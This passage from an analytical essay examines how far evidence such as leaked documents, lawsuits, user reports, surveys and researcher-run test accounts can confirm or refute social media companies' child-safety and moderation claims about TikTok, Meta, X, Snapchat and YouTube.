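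TikTok answered more fully in a lawsuit by the state of New York, which added the experiment to its claims. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that its tests may involve some users who "continued to receive the original experience". TikTok denied that this made the platform less safe for them. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, called the same experience "less safe by design".

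The two sides are making different comparisons. A user who stays on the old feed is no worse off than before, but is worse off than the other 90% if the new feed works. Accounts of the test also differ on whether anyone in the control group already had the safeguard, which affects TikTok's defence. Carville writes that TikTok "switched off" the safeguard for the control group. If some users already had the safer feed when TikTok moved them into the group, they lost a protection, and "continued" would be the wrong word for them.

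Congress could have learned about the test earlier. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, testified in March 2023, two weeks after the internal report. Asked how many user suicides it knew of, the company said in written answers that May that it did not think TikTok had caused any. The answers did not mention the test, according to The Next Web. The internal report shows whether TikTok withheld a protection, but not whether the feed contributed to Nasca's death. His parents sued in 2023, but a judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. An appeal is pending.

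### A reset button that did nothing

New York's lawsuit also includes an allegation about Algo Refresh, a TikTok tool that is supposed to reset a person's recommendations. According to Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, the state claims that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version that left their feeds unchanged, though they believed it had worked.

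People who press a reset button may feel that their feed has improved simply because they expect it to, and a dummy button can measure that effect. But unlike patients in a drug trial, these users did not know that they might get a placebo. The state also alleges that TikTok compared the groups to study how long people stayed on the app and the effect on advertising revenue. According to the lawsuit, a TikTok product manager objected in an internal chat, writing that the feature was about "transparency and control" and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

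These remain allegations. TikTok has broadly denied New York's claims and responded to this one by saying that "like most companies, we regularly test new products and features". If the state is right, this case is worse than the holdout group, because everyone who pressed the button had asked for a specific change and had reason to think they had got it, while TikTok's 2021 announcement made no promise to any particular user.

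### A time limit that saved a minute and a half

TikTok also promotes tools that limit how long teenagers spend on the app. One tool shows a prompt after 60 minutes of use a day by default, and parents can choose limits between 40 minutes and two hours. The company cites default screen-time limits as one of the safety features it launched voluntarily.

TikTok's internal findings on the tool became public by accident. In October 2024, 14 attorneys general sued the company after an investigation of more than two years. They had agreed to keep its documents confidential, but Kentucky's office redacted the passages so poorly that Kentucky Public Radio could read them by copying and pasting the text. Allyn and colleagues then reviewed all the redacted parts.

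According to those passages, TikTok's tests found that teenagers spent about 108.5 minutes a day on the app before the tool and about 107 minutes with it, a fall of 1.4%. Average use would have had to fall by 48.5 minutes to reach the 60 minutes in the tool's name, so the tool achieved about 3% of that reduction. Kentucky's complaint alleges that TikTok did not revisit the issue.

Internally, TikTok judged the tool by how far it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." An executive said another feature, videos that urge people to take a break, was useful as a "good talking point" with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

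TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He gave no other figure for the tool's effect in that statement. The tool could still have had a real benefit for a few people despite the small average effect. If one teenager in twenty cut their use by 30 minutes a day and nobody else changed, the average would fall by exactly 1.5 minutes. TikTok would need to publish the spread of results to make that argument. The figures also lack a sample size and a description of the comparison group, so the true effect might be somewhat larger or smaller than 1.5 minutes, or zero.

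Outsiders can rarely tell why a company publishes no results for such a tool, but in this case they can. TikTok tested the tool, found that it did poorly, and promoted the tool anyway, so a reader who took the missing figure as a sign of poor results would have been right.

### Meta's survey and its prevalence figures

In an internal survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), Meta asked Instagram users directly about bad experiences on the app. Critics have compared the results with Meta's published prevalence figures, but Meta objects that the two measure different things. This dispute makes the survey a harder case than TikTok's time limit.

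Meta is right about that, because a tiny share of views can reach many people, as with hate speech. If 100 out of 1,000 teenagers each see one post that encourages self-harm in a week, a perfect survey would show that 10% of them saw such a post. At 2,100 views per teenager, prevalence, the share of all views that were of such posts, would be about 0.005%. Both figures are correct, although the first is about two thousand times the second.

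The two methods also differ in who decides what counts as harmful. To measure prevalence, a reviewer compares each post with the company's rules. In a survey, the user decides, and may count an insult that the rules allow. TikTok's review of Nasca's account shows how large the difference can be. A reviewer applying TikTok's rules would have flagged about 750 of his 7,563 videos, but not about 5,500 others with themes of sadness or mental-health struggles, the kind of material that TikTok had called problematic in clusters.

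Meta's objection is a good reason not to call its prevalence figures false, but it doesn't justify publishing only those figures. Prevalence is a share of views, which is what an advertiser needs to estimate how often an ad will run next to a rule-breaking post. Even when accurate, it can mislead anyone who uses it to judge how likely a child is to be bullied or sexually harassed. That requires the share of children affected, and a survey comes much closer to measuring it, even though people forget things and understand the questions differently.

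### The New Mexico verdict

In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico had to decide whether Meta's statements about safety had misled the public. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in 2023 after investigators posed as children on Meta's platforms and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. During the trial, which lasted nearly seven weeks, jurors saw many internal Meta messages and reports and heard from the company's executives, engineers, and whistleblowers who had left.

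The state built its case around Meta's own conduct because of Section 230, the law under which the Nasca family's lawsuit had failed. The New Mexico Department of Justice says the complaint deliberately avoided suing Meta as a publisher of other people's posts. A company's safety claims are its own statements, not posts it hosts, which makes them an attractive target for a state.

Jurors considered statements by Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri, and global head of safety Antigone Davis. According to CBS News' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*, they worked through a checklist of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, including what it knew about its trouble enforcing the ban on users under 13, the prevalence of content about teenage suicide, and the role of its algorithms in prioritizing sensational or harmful content.

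Meta's lawyers told the jury that the company discloses the risks and works to remove harmful material, and acknowledged that some gets through. One of the lawyers, Kevin Huff, argued that Meta invests in safety because it is right and "good for business".

On 24 March the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices that took advantage of children's inexperience. The state's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*. The jury applied the maximum to 75,000 violations, for a total of $375 million. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, according to Ortutay and Huamani (2026) in *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg’s social media products are harmful for children*, so it takes in that sum in about 16 hours. Meta said it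 disagreed with the verdict and would appeal.

A verdict is stronger evidence than a leak because Meta could cross-examine the witnesses and show the jury its own documents. But the jury judged the case as a whole. Its total of 75,000 violations covers unfair practices as well as statements, so it doesn't show how many of the executives' statements were false, or by how much.

A judge then heard the second phase of the case without a jury. According to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), this trial ran from 4 to 22 May and addressed whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the community at large. In August, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that it had. He found that the state was in a teenage mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause". He ordered Meta to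 pay for measures against the harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*.

That brought the total to $942 million. The judge also ordered changes to the platforms, but they apply only to children in New Mexico and have no deadline, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Meta has said it will appeal this ruling too, and Torrez expects the process to take "months, if not years", according to the radio station KANW (2026). Meta has also settled with nearly every US state over young people's safety, agreeing to pay up to $18 billion and change how its platforms operate. Carville and Mekelburg do not say whether New Mexico is one of those states.

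### How much weight leaked documents can bear

People who leak documents or sue a company choose documents that support their case. The Kentucky material came from about 30 pages of a complaint and consisted mostly of the state's summaries of TikTok's studies and messages. If another TikTok study had found that the time limit helped teenagers who struggle to stop scrolling, Kentucky's lawyers would have had no reason to cite it. TikTok's accusation of cherry-picking is therefore plausible in general. The company could let outsiders check this by releasing the full studies, but its lawyers would probably advise against that during a lawsuit, and courts have sealed many of the documents. A Kentucky judge sealed the whole complaint after the radio station's report, at the request of the attorney general's office.

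Litigants also add their own interpretation. One widely quoted claim from the Kentucky complaint is that an average user is likely to become addicted to TikTok in under 35 minutes. TikTok itself found that people form a habit after 260 videos. The state's investigators changed "habit" to "addicted" and calculated the 35 minutes by assuming that every video lasts 8 seconds, a length they gave as an example of how short a TikTok video can be. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos take more than two hours.

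Numbers taken from internal documents often lack the details needed to judge them. The same complaint lists "leakage" rates, the share of rule-breaking content that TikTok failed to remove. They include 35.71% for content that normalises paedophilia, 39.13% for physical abuse of minors and 100% for content that fetishises minors. Despite the two decimal places, these percentages could come from very small samples, since 5 out of 14 is 35.71%, 9 out of 23 is 39.13%, and a rate of 100% could be a single video. TikTok may have used larger samples that give the same percentages, but if it checked only 14 items for the first category, the true rate could be anywhere between about 13% and 65%.

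An internal document may also be a draft or one employee's opinion. The project manager who wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent may have been describing company policy or just one team's target. Measured results, such as the fall from 108.5 to 107 minutes, are better evidence than remarks in a chat because a company can't dismiss them as one person's opinion. The March 2023 report on Nasca's account is even stronger evidence about the experiment itself, since TikTok wrote it about its own system and has confirmed in court that it runs such tests.

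Even a reliable document describes the company only as it was when the document was written, and lawsuits take years. The holdout test began in 2021 and the alleged placebo tests took place in 2023, but the public learned of both in 2026. By then TikTok's US business had new majority owners. In August 2026, when the US Department of Justice settled a separate case with TikTok over children's privacy, it wrote that the company had "implemented extensive measures" to protect younger users. The department had just agreed to a $400 million settlement and had its own reasons to present the outcome as a success. In the last of their 13 questions, the senators ask whether TikTok still runs experiments that withhold protections from minors to measure the effect on its business.

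## What users' accounts and surveys can show

Internal documents often reach the public years late, but users can see today what an app does on their own phones, such as when a filter lets something through or their posts stop getting views. The strength of this evidence depends on which company claim it contradicts.

### What one case can prove

If a platform claims that adults cannot message teenagers they don't know, a single such message disproves the claim, provided that three conditions hold. The teenager's account must show the right age, the restriction must be active in the country concerned, and the two accounts must have no connection that would allow messaging under the platform's rules.

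Suppose the platform claims to block 99.9% of such messages, and adults try to send a million. If the claim is true, 1,000 get through, and a reporter could find 20 affected families. If the platform blocks only 90%, 100,000 get through, and the reporter could also find 20 families. The 20 cases are therefore almost no help in estimating the blocking rate.

People don't report a random sample of what happens to them. If 500,000 people post about politics in a day and 1% of them get almost no views by pure chance, 5,000 people will be disappointed. If one in 50 of them complains publicly, there will be 100 complaints even though the platform has done nothing to cause them. People whose view counts went up have no reason to complain, and the most striking stories spread furthest.

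Users also have to guess at causes they cannot see. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, cite a representative US survey on how people concluded that a platform had secretly limited their reach. The most common sign, at 44%, was a drop in likes, views or similar figures, which can have many causes. Checking from a second account whether posts were visible, as 42% had done, is a much better test, at least for posts that have disappeared altogether.

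### Shadowbanning and Twitter's denial

Shadowbanning usually means that a platform hides a user's posts or reduces their reach without telling them. In July 2018, Vice News reported that the names of several prominent Republicans did not come up automatically in Twitter's search bar. Twitter answered "we do not shadow ban", as quoted in TheWrap's *Twitter Insists ‘We Do Not Shadow Ban’*. The company blamed a search issue, since resolved, that had affected hundreds of thousands of accounts across the political spectrum.

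The denial relied on a narrow definition of shadowbanning, which Gizmodo reported as "deliberately making someone's content undiscoverable to everyone except the person who posted it". Under that definition, Twitter could cut a user's audience by 95% without shadowbanning anyone. Twitter acknowledged that people might have to "do more work" to find tweets from accounts they followed, such as going to the person's profile. The word "deliberately" also made the denial impossible for users to disprove, because they can show that a tweet is missing but not that someone meant to hide it. In *Do Not Recommend*, Gillespie (2022) worries that the term "shadowbanning" helps platforms dodge criticism for this kind of reason.

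Kelley Cotter (2023), in *“Shadowbanning is not a thing”*, calls a related tactic "black box gaslighting". She interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and studied their online discussions of shadowbanning. Only the platform can see how its algorithm works, so people tend to treat it as the authority on the subject. Cotter argues that a platform can use that authority to make users doubt what they have observed and to make their criticism look uninformed. Seventeen interviews can't show how often Instagram limited anyone's reach. But her argument holds even if the influencers are sometimes wrong, because the company can dismiss sound and unsound complaints with the same denial, and users have no way to answer it.

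### Testing whether a bug was to blame

Twitter sometimes blamed bugs for restrictions that users had noticed. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2021), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested that explanation from outside the company. In April 2020 they checked more than 2.5 million profiles for visible signs of restriction, such as an account missing from search. They also mapped which users interacted with one another.

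If a bug restricted accounts at random, the restricted accounts would be scattered across the network. If it restricted 2% of accounts, for example, a circle of 30 people who talk to each other would contain 0.6 restricted accounts on average, and the chance of 10 or more would be about one in five billion. Le Merrer and his co-authors found that restricted accounts clustered among users who interacted, far more than a random bug could plausibly explain.

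The test rules out only a random bug, but software faults often affect particular kinds of user. Carlos Monje of Twitter told the US Senate that the 2018 search problem arose because the company had changed an algorithm that judged accounts by their behaviour. People who behave alike often talk to each other, so such a fault would also produce clusters, as would a deliberate policy against spam. The study is good evidence of a systematic cause, but it can't show whether that cause was deliberate or a mistake, or whether there was political bias. A later study by Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), which Ibrahim and Girmay summarise, repeatedly tested about 25,000 randomly chosen US accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and mostly affected accounts that looked like bots.

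Twitter's own disclosures later settled part of the argument. By December 2020, a Twitter help page acknowledged that the company might limit a tweet's reach, including in experiments. Two years later, Elon Musk, the new owner, gave selected journalists access to internal files, and one of them, Bari Weiss, reported on what she called secret blacklists. Axios' *Musk's second "Twitter Files" claims "secret blacklists"* (2022) noted that Twitter had long said it might reduce the visibility of rule-breakers, but had not always disclosed when it did so or who decided. Twitter's *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach* (2023) called "visibility filtering" one of the company's existing enforcement actions and admitted that it had "not historically been transparent" about using it. Users had been right that Twitter secretly limited people's reach, but the disclosures did not settle whether they were right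 about their own accounts or about the motive.

One user, the Dutch legal academic Danny Mekić, did find out that X (formerly Twitter) had restricted his account. In the autumn of 2023 he posted criticism of a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material, and other users told him they were having trouble finding his account. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) recounts that X took a month to answer his emails and then sent a general policy statement that neither confirmed nor denied a restriction. In January 2024 X's lawyers admitted that his posts about the law had triggered one, and that X had lifted it after a review. An Amsterdam court ruled for him that July and awarded him $1.87, the share of his subscription fee for the period of the restriction.

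Mekić's suspicion was correct. The likely cause was X's automated systems that look for child exploitation, which X described in a general reply, rather than political censorship or a random bug. These systems had apparently mistaken criticism of a law for the crime it addresses. Anyone could check the restriction by typing Mekić's name into the search bar, but Leerssen points out that a demotion in the recommended feed is much harder to prove. Even after winning, Mekić had received only about 10% of his data when a Dutch appeal court ordered X to hand over everything or pay €4,000 a day, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

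### TikTok after its change of owners

A company with a poor record of candour can still be right about a particular complaint. On 22 January 2026, a group of mostly American investors took control of TikTok's US business. One of them was Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of President Trump. Within days, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos about immigration raids and about Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis. Some saw zero views on their posts. California state senator Scott Wiener commented, "TikTok is now state-controlled media," according to Reason (2026).

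In Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026), the company said a power outage at a US data centre had led to a bug that showed some creators zero views even when people had watched their videos. If so, users were basing their suspicions on incorrect view counts. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, nevertheless opened a review, and his office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppressed posts critical of Trump, as quoted in *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing content critical of Trump* (2026). Even if a post got no views, which is easy to confirm, investigators would need to rule out the outage before concluding that TikTok suppressed it.

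In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven other academics compared posts that mentioned "ice", "alex pretti", "trump" or "epstein" with posts that mentioned "recipe" or "oscar". On 25 January, the day of the outage, posts on all of these subjects fell to almost zero. Posts about immigration raids and the Minneapolis shootings recovered about 24 hours later, and total views fell and recovered similarly. A censor would have had no reason to suppress recipes, so the outage is by far the better explanation for the general drop.

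The keyword "ice" picks up posts for and against the raids, and the overall trend would have looked much the same if TikTok had buried one critical post in 50. The researchers say they cannot rule out small-scale suppression. They also could not examine private messages, where some users reported that they could not send the word "Epstein". NPR also tried this and found that the block affected only some users, according to Michigan Public (2026). TikTok was still looking for the cause at the time.

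TikTok also said it had not changed its algorithm since the takeover. In Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), Guinaudeau replied that outsiders "can't verify" anything the company tells them about such changes. He and his colleagues warn against false accusations because a company has less to lose by engaging in political favouritism if people will accuse it of that whatever it does.

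### Why more data of the same kind may not help

In April 2026, three months after the takeover, Ibrahim and Girmay tried to measure political suppression on TikTok directly. They followed 67 accounts on opposing sides of three issues (immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine) and recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour, for a total of 556,946 observations. When they compared the hourly figures, one side seemed to get fewer views per follower. On Israel and Palestine, the calculated probability of so large a gap arising by chance was below 10^-140.

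But a video's view count at 3 p.m. is nearly the same as at 2 p.m. Treating the two as separate evidence is like interviewing one person 99 times and claiming 99 witnesses. When the researchers counted each account once, the gap nearly disappeared. They also shuffled the political labels at random, which removed any real difference, and counting hourly views still produced a statistically significant gap 95% of the time. A creator who cites a month of disappointing figures from one account has the same problem on a smaller scale.

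The result does not rule out suppression. The study had only 25 to 31 accounts for each of the two issues with enough data, so it could exclude only very large gaps. If neither side had an advantage, a randomly chosen account from one side would get more views per follower than a randomly chosen account from the other half the time. The data are still compatible with one side coming out ahead almost three times out of four, which would be a serious disadvantage for the other side.

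### New accounts on Instagram

In November 2026 the Nexus Project, a group that researches antisemitism, reported on several new Instagram accounts it had opened. On one, the first search result for "synagogue", which had over a million views, showed an AI-generated rabbi welcoming the Antichrist. After the researchers watched antisemitic videos for less than an hour, nearly the whole feed was antisemitic, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*.

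Meta replied that the report contained inaccuracies and that the prevalence of hateful conduct had "remained consistent" since 2025. Steady prevalence doesn't contradict what the group saw, because content that makes up a tiny share of all views can still fill some people's feeds. But the test doesn't support the group's claim that Meta's looser moderation since January 2025 was a turning point, which would require results from the same test before the change.

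Harrison Dupré, a reporter at the news site Futurism, then opened her own account and described the result in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account* (2026). She searched for "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism", and got a mixture of ordinary and hateful posts. Antisemitic conspiracy theories reached her home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. She writes that "all I did was search for a few neutral terms", but later says she also tapped on some of the hateful posts and scrolled through accounts that shared them. She did not like or follow anything. Her experiment therefore shows how strongly Instagram reacts to a little curiosity about such posts, but not what neutral searches do by themselves. To separate the two, she could have made the same searches from a second account and opened only the harmless results.

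Meta told her that opening an account just to engage with particular posts was "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". This is a fair objection to generalising from the tests. A few taps affect the feed of a new account far more than that of an account with years of likes, and neither test shows how many real users get such a feed. But real people do open new accounts, look up a religion and tap on something shocking. Some of the posts she described also seem to break Meta's own rules, which forbid claims that Jewish people control political or financial institutions. Both tests found Instagram recommending such material, so they are good evidence that its safeguards don't reliably prevent this. Researchers can learn more by running many such accounts under controlled conditions, as the next section describes.

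### Asking the same questions again and again

A survey can measure how common an experience is if the researchers choose whom to ask, because the sample can then include people with nothing to complain about. The *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California's Neely Center, uses a nationally representative panel with a sample of 1,965 American adults. The centre asks them about each service they use, and asks the panel the same questions every few months.

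The survey has two questions about harm. One is whether, in the past 28 days, the person has "personally witnessed or experienced something that affected you negatively" on the service. The other is whether they have seen content they "would consider bad for the world", with misleading, hateful or unnecessarily divisive content as examples. Users decide what counts as harmful, as they do in Meta's internal survey. Unlike Meta's, this survey covers competing platforms, and the centre publishes the results.

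Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* compares six survey rounds from March 2023 to January 2025. X had the highest share of users who reported seeing something bad for the world, at 33%, followed by Facebook at 25%. On that question, none of the 16 services changed by more than the margin of error. On personal harm, only Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, improved significantly, and that may be luck. With 16 services and the usual 95% threshold, there is about a 56% chance that at least one will show a "significant" change even if none has changed.

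So the trends do not visibly follow the companies' announcements. For example, Twitter announced during the first round that it would label hateful tweets and be more open about limiting their reach, but the platform, later renamed X, had the highest rate of negative experiences in every later round. This is weak evidence against the policy, which at first covered only some hateful tweets and began while the company was making many other changes.

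The survey would miss a modest reduction in bad experiences. On another question, about learning something useful, the margin of error for the two-year change was 4.0 percentage points for Instagram and 8.1 for Nextdoor. The survey could detect a large reduction if, for example, bad experiences were spread evenly across users. On X, a rate of 33% would then mean an average of 0.4 bad experiences per user in 28 days, and halving them would lower the rate to 18%. But if the same third of users saw such posts every day, nearly all of them would still answer yes after the number of posts had halved.

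Events outside the platforms also affect survey answers. In *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*, the most common new subject in people's descriptions of bad experiences was the Israeli invasion of Gaza, which had begun shortly before that survey round. *What on social media is bad for the world?* reports that the share of adults who saw content they considered bad for the world on any platform fell between March and October 2023 and then rose again. Comparing one platform's trend with its rivals' over the same months helps separate the effect of the news from that of a new filter, because wars and elections affect all platforms, though not equally.

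The index covers only adults, so it can't test features such as Instagram's Teen Accounts. *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a nationally representative survey of teenagers to fill that gap. If the researchers repeat it, parents will be able to compare its results with the companies' announcements.

The timing of a survey matters as much as its sample. The Neely Center's sixth round ended on 4 January 2025, three days before Meta announced its looser moderation, so it is an excellent baseline for judging that change. 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy* reports that three campaign groups later surveyed 7,000 users of Meta's platforms and found that most felt less safe since the change. That sample was more than three times as large as the Neely Center's, but it consisted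 of people from groups that Meta's hate speech rules are meant to protect. Their answers matter because weaker rules put them most at risk, but measuring how much more abuse they encounter would have required asking them the same questions before the change.

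## Tests of safety features with researcher-run accounts

A test account is one that researchers run, by hand or by program, to see how a platform treats a certain kind of user. The researchers choose the age listed on the account and record everything it does, so they know far more about it than they could about a complaining user's account. Other people can also repeat the test.

### How a test-account study works

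Researchers start with a company's claim, for example that adults cannot message teenagers who don't follow them. To test it, they create one account as a 14-year-old and another as an adult stranger, and script what each account will do. Then they carry out the script, record the screen, and repeat the test with new accounts.

If a company claims that its filter blocks every message it is meant to stop, one message that gets through disproves the claim. Ten blocked messages are only weak evidence for it, because a filter that misses a quarter of such messages would still block ten in a row about 6% of the time. Researchers need about 300 blocked attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 100.

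Many claims are that a feature reduces something, and testing them requires a control account. Suppose a teenager's test account sees 30 violent videos among 1,000, and an adult account that behaves the same way sees 60. The filter may have halved the number, which researchers couldn't tell from the teenager's account alone. Feeds also vary by chance, so researchers should run several accounts of each kind.

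Test accounts are poor at measuring how often real users come to harm. They can show that a stranger is able to reach a teenager, but not how many strangers try. Researchers who use test accounts to study YouTube's recommendations face the same problem, since real people don't behave like scripted accounts.

### Instagram's list of safety tools

Arturo Béjar worked on user protection at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He began testing Instagram's safety tools in March 2025 so that he could describe them accurately to regulators, he told Hendrix (2025) in *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*. He then brought in Cybersecurity for Democracy, Laura Edelson's university research group, and they tested the tools again together in June and July. Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, published the results that September in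 *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*.

Meta's website listed 53 safety tools for Instagram, and the team tested 47. It left out four that were not mainly about safety and two that it could only have tested by uploading harmful material. The team tested the teenage accounts when they were new, with default settings, and again after two weeks. It used other accounts to pose as a supervising parent or as someone trying to reach or bully a teenager.

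| Rating | Criteria | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Gone, or easy to get around by accident or with less than three minutes' effort | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Works as described, but only reduces harm, does not make the wider community safer, or is off by default | 9 (19%) |
| Green | Works, prevents harm, makes the wider community safer and is on by default | 8 (17%) |

Under the rubric, both green and yellow tools work as Meta described, which makes 17 of 47, or 36%. Fairplay (2025) wrote in its press release that "just 17%" did. The team also departed from the rubric when it rated two of the seven time-management tools green. The only two in that group that are on by default never appeared during testing, so both green ratings must have gone to tools that users have to turn on, and the rubric rates those no higher than yellow.

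The 47 items are also announcements rather than separate tools. Three of them concern protections against searches for self-harm or eating disorders, and all three were rated red because a slightly misspelled search gets past the list of blocked terms. Counting them as one would lower the share of red ratings only from 64% to 62%. A bigger problem is that the percentage gives equal weight to a button for deleting several comments at once and a ban on messages from strangers.

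### A message from a stranger and an insult from a classmate

In March 2021, Meta announced that adults could no longer start private chats with teenagers who don't follow them. Four years later, researchers used an adult test account to follow a teenage one that did not follow it back. When the adult account replied to the teenage account's Instagram Story, a post that disappears after a day, the reply opened a private chat, which disproved Meta's claim. Meta had fixed the fault by April, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the summer, but Meta had not deleted the chats that began this way or added a warning to them.

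Instagram also recommended adult strangers for the teenage accounts to follow. Once a teenager follows an adult, that adult can message them. This is a serious gap in the protection, but it doesn't make Meta's claim false, because the claim only covers adults the teenager doesn't follow.

Fairplay adds that tens or even hundreds of thousands of high-risk interactions may have taken place before the fix. The test can't support such an estimate, because the number depends on how many adults found and used the fault. The team says in the report's limitations section that it did not measure how often harm occurs.

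The team also tested a feature from July 2019 that asks people to reconsider a hurtful comment before they post it. They used one teenage account to comment "you are so ugly and stupid" to another. Meta had used this phrase as an example when it announced the feature, but no warning appeared.

A year later, Edelson and her colleagues tested the feature again with other insults and got the same result. *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* (2026), by CNN's Clare Duffy, reports that Instagram then said the prompt isn't meant to appear when the two users follow each other. That exception might explain both results, and testers could check by posting the same comment between accounts that don't follow each other. But if Instagram is right, the prompt doesn't help when the victim and the bully are classmates who follow each other, which must be common.

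A related prompt, for hurtful captions, did not appear in March 2025 but did in July. Failing to trigger a feature is therefore weak evidence that the company has removed it. The evidence is stronger when the setting is also gone, as with Take a Break, a reminder that Instagram had promoted heavily but that the team could no longer find in the menus.

### Meta's answer

In a statement carried by First Amendment Watch, Meta rejected the 2025 findings and said that it welcomed constructive feedback, "but this report is not that". It said that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive material, had fewer unwanted contacts and used Instagram less at night.

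Meta's claim and the team's findings could both be true. A search filter that anyone can bypass with a spelling mistake still blocks the correctly spelled term, so it may reduce the average teenager's exposure despite its red rating. The team also had no control accounts for testing claims of reduced exposure. For example, it marked several videos of graphic injuries as "not interested" and kept getting similar ones, but without an identical account on which the button was never used, it could not tell whether the button had reduced the number of such videos.

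Meta could settle the question by publishing a comparison with a holdout group of teenagers. Its statement gave no figures.

The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz confirmed some of the findings with his own tests and with internal Meta documents. In one test, he used simple variations of banned search terms to find material that Instagram was supposed to keep from teenagers.

### Four platforms and 86 features

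The Cybersafety Research Center, which New York University and Northeastern University run together, published Edelson's next study, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, on 29 June 2026. From December 2025 to June 2026, the researchers tested 86 features that Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat had advertised. They used accounts with children's birth dates and accounts of adults aged 25 or older. Some tests simulated a child using the app normally, others a teenager trying to get around a restriction, and others an adult with bad intentions trying to reach a child.

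A feature passed only if it worked as described and a child could "realistically use it", according to the researchers' summary in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. It had to be on by default or easy to turn on, and it had to withstand normal teenage behaviour. Thirty-five features passed and 51 failed.

| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
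| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |

The rates come from Duffy, and the numbers of failures are calculated from those rates. A chart in Northeastern Global News' *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* (2026) instead gives 20 failures for Instagram and 10 for YouTube, but those numbers would make the total 50 rather than 51.

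The table does not rank the platforms by safety. Snapchat had only 11 features in the test, so its failure rate would have been 64% instead of 73% if the researchers had judged one of them differently. A company that advertised only one minor feature would have a failure rate of zero if that feature worked, however dangerous the rest of its app was. Instagram's change from 64% in 2025 to 66% does not show a trend, because the researchers changed the rubric and left out parental controls the second time.

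The features that passed tend to remove a risk instead of filtering it. When a child under 13 signs up for TikTok, the app only lets them watch selected videos, with no search or messages. The app also stops the child from signing up again on the same device with an older birth date. Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private by default, so they are protected without changing any settings. YouTube's restrictions on search results also passed.

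By contrast, every tool against bullying failed on all four platforms, and only about one in three tools against compulsive use passed. Many filters relied on lists of blocked words, so a misspelling could get past them. Instagram's search bar suggested misspelled versions as researchers typed "eating disorder" from a child's account. After researchers searched for such material from a teenage account, TikTok suggested further searches, including one about how to pretend to eat.

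### What the companies said about the 2026 tests

Snapchat objected that many findings came from people "intentionally taking actions to bypass protections", which typical users don't do. That is a reasonable objection to using the results to estimate how often children come to harm, but a poor defence of a restriction on adult strangers, because adults who want to groom children will try to bypass it.

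Snapchat said in 2023 that teenagers would appear in search results only to people with several mutual friends. But the researchers found a teenager from an adult account just by typing the username into the search bar, and then sent a friend request. The New York Times did the same nearly a month after the researchers had told Snapchat about the problem, according to *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026), The Star's reprint of the newspaper's story. The adult could also send messages immediately, but in the researchers' test the teenager saw them only after accepting the request.

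TikTok said that its "internal review confirms these features are working as intended" but gave no results. Yet when a Times reporter tested the app in late June, after the researchers had informed TikTok, the harmful search suggestions were gone, so TikTok had apparently fixed a problem. After a few searches about dieting, the reporter's teenage account still filled up with posts that glorified extreme thinness.

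YouTube replied that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts said the tools gave them confidence. But the researchers did not test parental controls, and parents' confidence is not evidence that a tool works. YouTube had a better answer about its crisis-help screen, which the researchers had marked as a failure because a child can click past it to the search results. YouTube pointed out that a teenager who does so still sees only videos rated safe for that age group.

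Meta called the study "fundamentally flawed" and said it misrepresented features or gave no evidence in the vast majority of cases. The company also argued that some "missing" features may have had no reason to appear. For example, the researchers never saw a warning screen over a sensitive post, but perhaps no such post had entered their feeds. Meta may well be right about the warning screen. To check whether it works, testers would have to show the account a post that should trigger it.

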